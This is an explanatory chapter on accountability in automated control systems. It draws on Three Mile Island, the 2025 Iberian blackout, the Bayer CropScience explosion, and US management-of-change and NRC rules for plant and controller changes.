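Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was running at nearly full power at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 when the pumps that supplied its steam generators stopped. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of a presidential commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, describes what followed:

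1. The pressure rose. The relief valve opened automatically after 3 seconds, and the reactor shut itself down after 8.
2. At 13 seconds, the pressure had fallen enough for the valve to close. The controller cut the power that held it open, but the valve stuck.
3. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve was shut.
4. After two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute.
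5. The water level in the pressuriser kept rising. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, an operator switched one off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.
6. The main cooling pumps began to shake because steam was mixing with the water. The operators switched them off in two stages, the second about 100 minutes into the accident, and the core then overheated.
7. After 2 hours and 22 minutes, the operators closed a second valve in the same pipe, which stopped the leak.

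The light showed whether the relief valve had power, not whether it was open. It was a faithful explanation of the controller, in the opening section's sense, because the controller had commanded the valve to close. But the operators needed to know the state of the plant, and no instrument measured the valve's position directly.

The pressuriser level misled them in a different way. Normally the pressuriser is the only part of the circuit that contains steam, so a high level means that the circuit is full. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion they could lose control of the pressure. With the valve stuck open, however, water flowed up towards the leak and steam forming elsewhere in the circuit pushed more water after it, so the level rose while the circuit emptied. The gauge was roughly accurate, but the rule for interpreting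 it worked only when the rest of the circuit contained no steam.

In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped through the valve and a drain line, more than a third of the circuit's capacity. The leak averaged 320 gallons a minute, and the emergency pumps could have supplied about three times that at full flow. The comparison is rough, because the leak would have been faster at a higher pressure, but it shows why leaving the pumps at full flow would have kept the core covered.

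Other instruments did indicate a leak. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so the operators discounted the heat. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on the back of the control panel. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The falling pressure was also a sign that the reactor was losing water, but the operators' training had given them little help in interpreting low pressure combined with a high water level.

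Engineers discovered years later that about half the core had melted. Little radiation escaped, and the Kemeny Commission concluded that the main effect on public health was mental stress.

### What the Kemeny Commission found

The commission called the operators' actions the major factor that turned a minor incident into a serious accident. It also found that the equipment was good enough to prevent serious damage if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But most of its criticism concerns the reasons trained and licensed operators switched the cooling off.

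The operators' training covered normal running much better than serious accidents. They practised on a simulator owned by the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, but it could not reproduce the combination of falling pressure and rising water level. The written procedures for a leak were confusing, and the control room was poorly designed for an emergency.

The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, also had a warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at another of its reactors, Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the operators cut the emergency injection for the same reason. The reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote to colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions about when to stop the pumps, but the plants never received them.

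The commission held the plant's owner, its suppliers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for these failures. It concluded that, with so many deficiencies, "an accident like Three Mile Island was eventually inevitable". A separate inquiry for the regulator, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin (1980), also found that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management rather than hardware.

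The commission's findings about the operators are easy to misread. It is true that the accident would have been minor if they had left the pumps running. It would also have been minor if the valve had closed, if the panel had shown its position, or if the manufacturer had passed on the warning. The first of these facts makes the operators' decision a cause, but it doesn't settle how much blame they deserve. (A simple ban on switching off emergency pumps would not have been a complete remedy, since unusual emergencies can require operators to depart even from the conditions of a plant's licence.)

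### Ten power lines and a control mode

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electric power. The Government of Spain's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A*, the published version of an official committee's report, is the fullest public record of the operators' decisions. It shows that the control centre of Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, spent the half-hour before the blackout dealing with two problems whose remedies conflicted.

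One problem was oscillation. Generators across continental Europe turn in step at a frequency of 50 cycles per second, but groups of them can start to swing against each other. Damping measures how quickly these swings die away. If it is too low, the swings can grow until part of the grid disconnects.

The other problem was voltage. Spain's main lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV) and may run between 380 and 435 kV. The voltage depends largely on reactive power, the energy that moves back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields around equipment without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the voltage. Operators can absorb some of the surplus by connecting coils called shunt reactors, which are unrelated to nuclear reactors.

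| Time | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 11:08–11:20 | Three 400 kV lines connected | Damping |
| 12:04–12:05 | Four shunt reactors disconnected | Raising low voltage |
| 12:07 | Scheduled exports to France cut by 800 megawatts (MW) to 1,500 | Damping |
| 12:07–12:08 | Five more lines connected | Damping |
| 12:11 | Direct-current link to France switched to fixed power | Damping |
| 12:17–12:24 | Four more shunt reactors disconnected | Raising low voltage |
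| 12:20 | Scheduled exports to France cut to 1,000 MW | Damping |
| 12:21 and 12:25 | Two more lines connected | Damping |
| 12:26–12:28 | Five shunt reactors connected | Lowering high voltage |
| 12:27 | Scheduled exports to Portugal begin to fall from 2,545 to 2,000 MW | Damping |

The first three lines were Pinar–Tajo, Arcos–Cabra and Pierola–Vandellós. The names of the other seven are blacked out in the committee's published report. S&P Global quotes the European investigators as saying that the lines connected in response to the oscillations were in the south of Spain.

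A direct-current link connects Santa Llogaia in Spain with Baixas in France. It normally runs in "AC emulation", in which its flow varies with conditions on both sides of the border, as it would on an ordinary line. The operators switched it to fixed-power mode, in which it carries a set amount regardless of those conditions, and set it to export 1,000 MW.

These steps came from a protocol that Red Eléctrica had agreed with RTE, its French counterpart. When damping falls too low or large swings persist, the protocol calls for one or more measures, including switching to fixed-power mode, connecting lines and reducing exports. The committee's summary of the protocol does not mention checking voltage before applying these measures.

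The first large oscillation began at 12:03 and lasted 4 minutes and 42 seconds. The link's switch to fixed-power mode at 12:11 can't have stopped this oscillation, which had already ended. The second began at 12:19, after the switch, and lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The European panel credits the measures as a group with damping the oscillations, and the published timings don't show how much each measure contributed.

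### How damping raised the voltage

A power line both produces and consumes reactive power. Its net output is roughly

BV² − XI²

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are constants that depend on the line. A lightly loaded line carries little current, so it produces more reactive power than it consumes.

Suppose that a line produces 60 units and consumes 20, leaving a surplus of 40. (The numbers are invented.) The operators now connect an identical line beside it, and the current divides equally. Each line still produces 60, but half the current means a quarter of the consumption, or 5 units per line:

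2 × (60 − 5) = 110 units

The surplus has almost tripled, although the lines deliver the same useful power as before. Red Eléctrica had left some lines disconnected that spring day because demand was low and connecting them would have raised the voltage.

Cutting exports had a similar effect. Less power flowed from the solar plants in the south-west towards France, so the lines carried less current. Spain also had to generate less. Its wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell they absorbed less. The Government of Spain attributes the rise in voltage to the added lines and the reduced exports, and does not identify a separate effect of the change in control mode.

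The shunt reactors added to the problem. The oscillations made the voltage swing by more than 30 kV at some substations, and the operators disconnected eight shunt reactors when it dipped. They later connected five, but only three of these were among the eight. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the briefing on the main European investigation, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to switch each reactor by hand, and there was no time to connect the rest. (ENTSO-E is the association of European transmission grid operators.)

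The damping measures alone did not push the voltage over its limit. At 12:30 the voltage was between 410 and 420 kV and falling. At 12:32 it began to climb across the whole grid, rising at one substation from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds. Red Eléctrica attributed the climb to several simultaneous changes, including the adjustment of exports to Portugal (one of the damping measures), lower output from renewable plants, the loss of small generators, and too little absorption of reactive power by the plants responsible for controlling voltage.

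### The last 33 seconds

At 12:32:57, a transformer serving several power plants in Granada disconnected. The plants had been supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, so the voltage rose further when they dropped out. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed almost at once by 928 MW across five provinces. Each loss raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect, and by 12:33:30 the grid had collapsed.

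An automatic defence then worked as designed but may have made things worse. When frequency falls, the grid cuts off some customers, which normally restores the balance between supply and demand. But the underlying problem was high voltage, and cutting off customers left the lines even more lightly loaded. The committee considers it likely that this raised the voltage further.

The operators also had incomplete information on their screens. Red Eléctrica measured 418 kV on its side of the Granada transformer just before the disconnection, well within the limit. The plants' protective equipment recorded about 243 kV on the other side, which would correspond to roughly 440 kV at the transformer's nominal ratio. The transformer adjusting too slowly could explain the difference. But other recordings from the plants showed lower values, so the committee thought the equipment might have disconnected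 too early. Red Eléctrica also could not directly monitor generators smaller than 1 MW, many of them on rooftops.

The mode change also affected the collapse. At 12:33:19, Spain was drawing 4,609 MW from France through ordinary lines while the direct-current link was sending 802 MW back to France. The committee estimates that AC emulation could have provided up to 3,000 MW more support and slowed the fall in frequency. It doubts that this would have prevented the blackout, because the high voltage would still have disconnected plants.

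*Incidente 28 abril 2025* (Red Eléctrica, 2025) includes a simulation of the link in AC emulation, which also ends in a blackout, with more than 12,000 MW lost in the first five seconds. The link would have switched itself to fixed power after three seconds for safety. In a second simulation, the plants responsible for controlling voltage meet their obligations and the grid survives. Both results favour Red Eléctrica, which chose the alternatives to test. The presentation doesn't include a simulation in which the ten lines stayed disconnected, or one in which an additional plant was available to control voltage in the south.

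### Competing accounts of the blackout

Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) puts most of the responsibility on power plants. It argues that some plants disconnected even though the voltage was within the permitted range, and that others failed to absorb reactive power as the rules required. It attributes the oscillations to a possible fault inside a generating plant. It also defends the mode change as effective and says the change did not cause Spain to lose European support. According to the report, the plants the company had scheduled would have been enough if all of them had complied.

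The committee found evidence for parts of this account. A solar plant in Badajoz began to oscillate at about 12:03, with swings of around 70% of its previous output, while similar plants nearby ran steadily. One conventional plant in the south absorbed reactive power with no visible relation to the voltage. Another absorbed less than a third as much at 12:32 on the day of the blackout as it had during a voltage surge on 22 April, so it evidently could have absorbed more.

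But the committee also examined Red Eléctrica's planning. A plant scheduled to control voltage in the south-west broke down on the evening of 27 April. Red Eléctrica arranged cover from another plant only until 9 a.m., because it expected the voltage to remain manageable. This left 11 thermal plants to control voltage at 12:30, the lowest number on any day that year. At about 12:18, the operators began looking for another plant in the south, but the fastest one needed an hour and a half to start.

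The owners of conventional plants told the committee that their plants had run as usual. The company responsible for the Granada transformer said that its protection was correctly set. The Portuguese research institute INESC TEC (2025) and an economic consultancy carried out a preliminary study using data from members of AELEC, an association of large Spanish electricity companies. Their account differed from that of Red Eléctrica and the committee, and began with overvoltages in previous years, voltage fluctuations in the preceding days and the schedule made the day before. They also noted that Red Eléctrica alone held some of the data needed for a fuller analysis.

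In defence of renewable companies, industry associations also pointed out in a joint statement, reported by Strategic Energy Europe, that the law did not yet allow renewable plants to take part in voltage control. The committee confirms that many had the necessary technology, but the rules required them to keep a fixed ratio between useful and reactive power. It also reports that almost 22% of the 850 largest installations were not keeping to their required ratio at the time.

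ENTSO-E convened a panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary, whose grids were unaffected. The panel also included staff from Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator. A factual report in October 2025 reconstructed the events, and a final report in March 2026 analysed their causes (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*). According to Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, the factual report found that the measures damped the oscillations and that the voltage rose but stayed within its operating range.

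The final report kept that finding and identified no single root cause. Its briefing lists eight contributing factors without ranking them or weighting them numerically. One is lower line loading after the damping measures. Others include the narrow gap between Spain's upper voltage limit and the level at which plants disconnect, the fixed ratio at renewable plants, incorrect protection settings and the manual switching of shunt reactors.

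The panel's findings also complicate Red Eléctrica's claim that plants broke the rules. Some conventional plants did diverge from the requirements. But the rules required their reactive power to match the target only 75% of the time, did not specify how quickly it should respond, and imposed no financial penalty for missing the target. A plant could therefore comply and still be of little use during a one-minute surge.

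In *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026), a power-systems engineer at Imperial College London, gives more weight to the conflict between the two problems and identifies overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability as the direct cause. This is compatible with the panel's list of factors, but it draws attention to the protocol, which prescribed a change to the grid as a remedy for oscillations without accounting for all the change's other effects.

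The panel expressly declined to assign legal responsibility and left that to national authorities. In the same month, Spain's competition and markets regulator, CNMC (2026), recommended technical, operational and regulatory changes.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident despite having had only limited control, while the system and its makers keep their reputation. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish, an anthropologist, developed the idea from several accidents, including Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

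As Bainbridge described, automation leaves people to take over when something fails. People looking for the cause of an accident then find a human decision near the end of the sequence, while the design decisions that shaped it were made years earlier by many people. This makes "operator error" a convenient explanation even when it is incomplete.

Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone fits Three Mile Island well up to a point. The operators were the last people who could have prevented the damage, and their instruments and training led them towards the wrong choice. Early accounts emphasised their errors. But the Kemeny Commission, the most authoritative inquiry, moved much of the responsibility to the owner, the manufacturer and the regulator rather than leaving the operators to absorb the blame. The accident also can't serve as an independent test of the idea, because Elish used it to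 develop the idea.

The Iberian blackout is a better test of the idea, which fits less well here. The control centre staff, who connected the lines and changed the control mode, were nearest to the events, but none of the main accounts singles them out. The companies blamed one another, and the committee and the panel spread responsibility across planning, plants and rules.

One reason may be that the control-room staff followed a written protocol, so anyone faulting their actions has to criticise the organisations that agreed it. Another is that the dispute involves large companies facing possible legal claims, and they gain little from blaming an individual employee. Companies can still shift blame in a similar way. Red Eléctrica emphasises non-compliant plants and the generators emphasise Red Eléctrica's schedule, which in each case draws attention away from their own role. But these organisations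 had far more control than a single operator, so calling any of them a crumple zone would stretch the term.

### Blame when a person and a machine both make mistakes

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) tested how people assign blame. Participants read about fictional accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. A primary driver, who normally drove, shared control of the car with a secondary driver, who could step in. Either could be a person or a machine.

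In some stories, the primary driver drove correctly and the secondary driver wrongly intervened. Participants blamed the secondary driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. In other stories, the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it, so both were at fault. When one was a person and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less.

Both patterns apply to Three Mile Island. When the operators cut the emergency injection, they overrode a correct automatic action, and the experiments suggest that people would blame them for it. The stuck valve is closer to the other pattern. Equipment failed, the operators didn't correct the failure, and people would tend to understate the equipment's share of the blame. A hearing that focused on the human mistakes could therefore leave a bad control panel in use.

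Awad and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about cars. They warn that faulty automation may get too little attention if juries set the standards case by case, and suggest that national legislation may be needed instead.

The experiments measure people's first judgments after they read a short story that states the mistakes. Official investigators spend months establishing what the mistakes were, and they can examine training, maintenance and earlier warnings. The results are therefore better evidence about how the public or a jury might react than about official inquiries. The Iberian blackout also differs greatly from the situation tested, because it involved dozens of companies and no single driver.

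### When operators should answer for their choices

The term "moral crumple zone" describes blame that falls on the wrong person, but operators can still be to blame. If every mistake in a control room were the designer's fault, designers could in turn blame their budgets or the regulator, and nobody would answer for the mistakes. Operators who have real authority over a system and adequate information about it make their own choices, and other people's safety depends on those choices.

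Philosophers usually hold someone responsible for an action only if the person had control over it and knew, or should have known, what it might lead to. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapt these conditions to automation, arguing that at least one person involved in designing or using a system should understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects. An organisation that puts someone in charge without meeting these conditions can blame that person for failures but has not made them responsible.

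In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found failings by both the driver and Uber. The driver had been looking at a phone instead of monitoring the road. The board also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency. The driver could have seen the road and had the authority to brake, so some blame was fair. But the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The legal outcome therefore looks more like a moral crumple zone than the board's findings do.

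The table applies the same conditions to the two main accidents, and adds the time available.

| People | What they could change | What they could know | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island operators | Emergency pumps and valves | Pressure and temperature, but not the valve's position | Minutes at first, then over two hours |
| Managers and engineers at the reactor's manufacturer | Instructions and simulator training | The similar failure at Davis-Besse | About 18 months |
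| Spanish control-room staff | Lines, exports, shunt reactors and the link's mode | Damping and voltage on the main grid, but not at every plant | About half an hour, then seconds |
| Red Eléctrica's planners | Which plants to schedule | The breakdown in the south-west and recent voltage swings | Overnight |
| Power plant owners | Protection settings and voltage control | Their legal requirements and their own equipment | Months or years |

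The operators at Three Mile Island had enough authority but poor information. They still bear some responsibility, because the pressure stayed low and the discharge pipe stayed hot for more than two hours. The case for blaming them is weakest for the first few minutes, when they cut the injection as their training had led them to, and gets stronger for the later period, as signs of a leak accumulated. The manufacturer had more time than the operators and a clear written warning.

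In Spain, Red Eléctrica's planners knew about the broken plant and had dealt with a voltage surge on 22 April that disconnected large industrial customers. The ministry had asked the company to explain the surge and received its answer shortly before 11 a.m. on the day of the blackout. But the planners had managed without trouble on several earlier days with similar numbers of plants in the area, and they had some reason to expect plants to follow the rules. Their responsibility depends partly on whether they already knew, or should have known, that plants were not complying. The plant owners are responsible for wrong settings and for plants that did not respond as required, but not for a fixed ratio that the law imposed.

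The control-room staff had to act on the oscillations within minutes and could reasonably rely on the protocol. Red Eléctrica and RTE had agreed on it in advance, when they had time to calculate how adding lines and reducing exports would affect the voltage on a day of low demand.

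## Rules for changing controls in chemical and nuclear plants

US law requires hazardous chemical plants and nuclear power stations to look for the side effects of a change before making it. Engineers call the procedure for reviewing, authorising and recording changes "management of change". Operators can propose a revision based on a controller's explanation, but the company that runs the plant has to check the proposal and answers to the regulator for the result.

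### Which changes count in a chemical plant

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, issued the chemical rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*, in 1992. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, under the title *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. The rule covers, with some exceptions, sites that hold a listed quantity of a dangerous chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid.

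Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, operating procedures and facilities. The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", which is one that satisfies the design specification. A new temperature sensor built to the same specification as the old one is exempt, but a pump with a higher capacity than the specification allows counts as a change, even if it fits the same pipes.

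The exemption is harder to apply to software. Suppose a plant retrains a learned controller, which then follows different rules. The new version may count as a replacement in kind if the design specification requires only that the controller keep the temperature below a limit, but not if the specification includes the controller's rules. Neither the chemical rule's provisions on change nor the main nuclear rule on plant changes mentions artificial intelligence, so companies have to fit learned controllers into categories written for other equipment.

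Before any change, the employer's procedures must make sure that somebody addresses:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effects on safety and health
- the necessary changes to operating procedures
- the time period for the change
- the authorisation it needs

The employer must then inform and train the affected staff and contractors before the process restarts, and update the safety information and operating procedures. If the safety information changes, the modified plant also needs a pre-startup safety review, which confirms, among other things, that the equipment matches its design and that the training is complete.

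### A setpoint and a safety limit

In an invented example, a chemical reaction releases heat in a reactor vessel. The plant's safety information gives an upper temperature limit of 150°C, and its operating procedures allow any setpoint from 140 to 150°C. A predictive controller is holding the vessel at 150°C. According to its explanation, the limit is reducing output, and each extra degree would be worth about $50 an hour.

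An operator who moves the setpoint from 145 to 149°C stays within the approved range and doesn't need a new review. Guidance in an appendix to the rule says that operators need flexibility within the established limits, but that operating outside them requires management of change. Raising the limit itself to 158°C is therefore a change, although both adjustments may be made by typing a new number on the operator's screen.

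The operator first has to find out which limit the explanation refers to, because the controller's limit may be stricter than the plant's documents require. If the controller's limit were 147°C, for instance, raising it to 149°C would stay within the approved temperature range, though the plant's procedures might still require permission to edit the controller.

### Working through the change

The operator's proposal appears to be worth 8 × 50 = $400 an hour. To check its technical basis, an engineer compares the heat from the reaction with the heat that the cooling system can remove. At temperature T, in degrees Celsius, these are

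heat produced = 400 × 2^((T − 150)/10) kilowatts

maximum heat removed = 5 × (T − 30) kilowatts

The heat from the reaction doubles with every 10-degree rise, while the cooling capacity grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the vessel and the 30°C cooling water. The engineer also considers a larger pump that would raise the 5 in the second formula to 6.5.

| Temperature (°C) | Heat produced (kW) | Cooling capacity, present pump (kW) | Cooling capacity, larger pump (kW) |
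|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 400 | 600 | 780 |
| 154 | 528 | 620 | 806 |
| 158 | 696 | 640 | 832 |
| 162 | 919 | 660 | 858 |

With the present pump, once the temperature passes about 156.6°C, the reaction produces more heat than the cooling can remove. The temperature then keeps rising by itself, which chemists call a runaway reaction. The 150°C limit leaves a margin of 6.6 degrees, and the operator's proposal would leave none. The larger pump raises the runaway threshold to about 160.9°C, so the limit could rise to 154°C without reducing the margin.

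The engineer also has to consider a complete loss of cooling, in which the larger pump has failed and can't help. Suppose the contents take 20,000 kilojoules to warm by one degree and start to decompose at 170°C. The staff have 9.0 minutes to stop the reaction if cooling fails at 150°C, but only 6.1 minutes if it fails at 154°C.

The controller's explanation was faithful, but it contained neither the runaway temperature nor the shorter response time. The change record could read as follows.

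| Question | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| What is changing? | Upper limit from 150 to 154°C, and a larger cooling pump. The original proposal of 158°C is rejected. |
| What is the technical basis? | The heat calculation, with tests of the new pump. Estimated gain: $200 an hour before the cost of the pump. |
| How does it affect safety and health? | Runaway margin of 6.9 degrees. Response time after a loss of cooling falls from 9.0 to 6.1 minutes. Engineers have rechecked the alarms and the pressure-relief system. |
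| Which procedures change? | The operating limit, the response to a high temperature and the emergency shutdown, which staff must complete within five minutes. |
| How long does it last? | 90 days, then back to 150°C unless the plant approves an extension. |
| Who authorises it? | The operations manager and a process safety engineer who did not propose the change. |
| Who needs training? | Every shift, and the maintenance contractor, before restart. |
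| Which documents change? | The safe temperature limit, the pump data and the heat calculation. |

The rule lets the employer choose who authorises changes. The plant also chose the 90-day period, but the appendix recommends time limits because temporary changes otherwise tend to become permanent. As the building-cooling example showed, a short trial may still miss slow damage such as corrosion, so somebody should inspect the vessel before the new limit becomes permanent.

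### The bypassed interlocks at Bayer CropScience

In August 2008, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. The US Chemical Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its final report in 2011.

The vessel used hot solvent to break down waste containing methomyl, a toxic insecticide. Its interlocks, automatic controls that block an action until certain conditions are met, prevented operators from adding methomyl before the solvent was hot enough. In cold solvent, methomyl builds up instead of decomposing, and if the mixture then warms, a large amount can decompose at once.

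The plant was restarting after a long shutdown in which the company had replaced the vessel and installed a new control system. Operators bypassed the interlocks, as they had before because the heater had difficulty reaching the required temperature. They added methomyl without first filling the vessel with solvent and heating it. When the pressure rose, control room staff sent two workers to investigate, and the vessel burst while they were nearby.

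The board found that the accident resulted from departures from the written start-up procedure, including bypassing the interlocks. It also criticised an inadequate pre-startup safety review and poor training on the new control system. The company had planned the new control system as a change but had not properly prepared the plant and its staff for it. The bypass was a change in operating practice that had become normal without a proper review.

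The operators knew that the interlocks were blocking the feed because a weak heater had left the solvent too cold. Replacing the heater would have fixed the cause, but the interlocks were bypassed instead, which removed the protection. Adding methomyl at a lower temperature was unsafe, and a management-of-change review should have required someone to justify it.

### Eight tests for a nuclear plant

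A US nuclear plant's licence rests partly on its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the calculations showing that it is safe. The licence also includes technical specifications, which are binding limits and conditions. Under section 50.59, as given in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the licence holder can change the plant or procedures described in the report without prior approval only if the change requires no amendment to the technical specifications and passes eight tests.

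The definition of a change includes modifying how the plant controls a safety function. The relevant procedures also include assumptions about what operators will do and how quickly. Reducing the response time from 9 to 6 minutes, as in the chemical example, could therefore matter even if no equipment changed.

The table paraphrases the tests and adds invented examples of changes to controls that could fail them.

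| Prior approval is needed if the change would cause | Possible example |
|---|---|
| More than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident | A new controller stops the main cooling pumps more often |
| More than a minimal increase in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions | An emergency pump now depends on an unreliable sensor |
| More than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident | Valves take longer to contain a radioactive leak |
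| More than a minimal increase in the consequences of a malfunction | The controller no longer starts a backup fan when a filter fan fails |
| The possibility of a new type of accident | One software fault can disable two systems that used to be separate |
| The possibility of a malfunction with a new result | A valve that used to fail closed can now fail open |
| A design limit for a barrier against radioactivity to be exceeded or altered | The new control settings require a higher limit on fuel temperature |
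| A departure from an approved method of safety evaluation | The company uses a less cautious calculation to justify new control settings |

If any answer is yes, the company must obtain a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before making the change. If every answer is no, the company must keep a written evaluation that gives its reasons. It must also send the NRC a brief description of its changes, with a summary of each evaluation, at least every 24 months.

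The first four tests permit small increases in risk, which can accumulate. Section 50.59 treats the safety report as already including earlier changes made under the same process, so the company compares each new proposal with the current plant. If a 5% increase in the frequency of an accident counted as minimal, ten such changes would raise the frequency by 63%. The pruned decision trees described earlier had a similar problem. A company can guard against this accumulation by tracking the total increase since the original analysis.

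### The changes proposed in 2026

In July 2026, the NRC proposed two amendments to section 50.59 as part of a much larger revision of its reactor rules, which it described as its most comprehensive update to reactor licensing in decades (NRC, 2026). The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, estimates that the revision would save the regulator and the industry a total of $1.86 billion.

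The first amendment would allow a company to use calculated risks to show that a change passes the first two tests. The main measures would be the expected frequencies of damage to the reactor core and of a large, early release of radioactivity. The risk model would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC would have to have accepted it in an earlier application. The company would also have to maintain safety margins and several layers of protection. The other six tests would still apply.

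Numbers could make decisions more consistent than judgments about what "minimal" means. But a model can fully cover a new learned controller only if it includes a credible estimate of how often the controller will choose a dangerous action. Failure records for pumps and valves don't provide that estimate.

Under the second amendment, a company could change a method used in safety evaluations without separate approval if it followed an NRC-approved programme for testing the method and measuring its uncertainty. The NRC argues that the current rule discourages companies from using more accurate calculations, because switching to them may require a licence amendment.

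More accurate calculations can also remove a safety margin left by an older, cautious method. Suppose the chemical engineer's formula overstates the heat from the reaction by about 11%, so the first number should be 360 instead of 400. With the larger pump, correcting it would raise the calculated danger point from 160.9 to 162.6°C. The vessel would be no safer than before, but the company could justify a higher limit. Whether it should raise the limit depends on how certain the new figure is and what other errors the old margin was covering.

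*A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) gives 31 August as the deadline for public comments. The amendments were apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the same presidential order. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC has also proposed reducing routine recordkeeping and making the licensing of control-room staff more flexible.

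### Departing from the licence in an emergency

An operator facing an emergency may not have time for a 50.59 evaluation. Section 50.54(x) (eCFR) therefore allows a nuclear plant to take reasonable action that departs from its licence or technical specifications. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, with no immediately apparent alternative within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection.

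Section 50.54(y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the action beforehand. An NRC notice, *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, explains that this is the lowest-ranking person who may approve it, so someone with greater authority may do so instead. (After a plant has permanently shut down and removed its fuel from the reactor, a certified fuel handler may also give approval.)

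These conditions limit the provision to emergency overrides. Suppose that a controller at a nuclear plant keeps a valve shut because the technical specifications require it, but opening the valve is the only apparent way to cool the core. A senior operator may approve opening it. If the company then wants the controller to open the valve in every similar case, it must put the new rule through the normal revision process.

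The provision requires an override to be reasonable and immediately needed, so a sincere belief that it is necessary doesn't by itself make it lawful. Such a belief may explain a mistake, as at Three Mile Island.

A newer set of rules for advanced reactors, eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, allows plants to adjust their output to follow electricity demand if unsafe requests can be refused immediately. An automated control system may refuse them without a person approving each refusal. A person must still approve any departure from the licence in an emergency, though at some plants this can be a generally licensed reactor operator instead of a senior operator.

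### Reviewing controllers that change every day

A two-week review is too slow for a controller that changes every night, like the learned controller for the hotel cooling system. By the time the reviewers finish, the controller may have changed 14 times. Delaying a new version can also be dangerous if it corrects a fault.

Plants can avoid much of this delay by approving a range of changes in advance. In the chemical example, the company could let the controller choose any setpoint from 140 to 154°C as long as the larger pump is running. If maintenance staff temporarily refit the old pump, the upper limit must return to 150°C, because at 154°C the runaway margin would be only 2.6 degrees.

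The review also has to consider combinations. Suppose that the plant wants to raise the feed rate by 15%, and that this produces 15% more heat at any temperature. With the larger pump, the runaway margins are:

| Upper temperature limit | Normal feed | 15% more feed |
|---|---|---|
| 150°C | 10.9 degrees | 8.6 degrees |
| 154°C | 6.9 degrees | 4.6 degrees |

Changing either the temperature or the feed alone keeps the margin above the original 6.6 degrees, but changing both does not. Separate approvals could therefore permit an unsafe combination. The company needs to approve a range for the two together, such as a temperature limit that falls as the feed rises.

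For a learned controller, the approval could also specify the tests that each new version must pass, the conditions for returning to an older version, and a separate layer of software that enforces the limits. Engineers would review the tests and limits carefully once, and the plant could apply them every night. Similarly, under the NRC's proposed programme for evaluation methods, the regulator would approve a process for establishing that models are credible instead of reviewing every model. In European law, the concept of substantial modification determines which later changes an earlier assessment covers.

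Approval in advance works best when the permitted range is easy to state and check, such as a maximum temperature rather than "any improvement to the controller". Under the chemical rule, if a nightly update changes how staff must respond to an alarm, the employer has to train them before the affected part of the process starts up with the new version. A plant that can't train staff that often shouldn't make such changes nightly. It could let the controller adjust its setpoints daily and save changes to alarms and emergency responses for a scheduled review.

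### The missing explanation

Neither rule expressly requires a company to keep a copy of the explanation that led to a change. The chemical rule requires written procedures and updated documents, but its management-of-change paragraph doesn't explicitly require a written answer to every question for every change. The nuclear rule requires a written evaluation, which has to justify the decision not to seek an amendment but doesn't have to say why somebody wanted the change.

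Suppose an accident follows the temperature change in the example. Investigators would want to know whether the controller's explanation was wrong, the operator misunderstood it, or the engineer made a mistake in the heat calculation. If the explanation was wrong, the same controller may be misleading operators at other plants. Without a record of the explanation, investigators may find only the engineer's calculation and the signatures of the people who approved it, and those people could take the blame for an error that began elsewhere.

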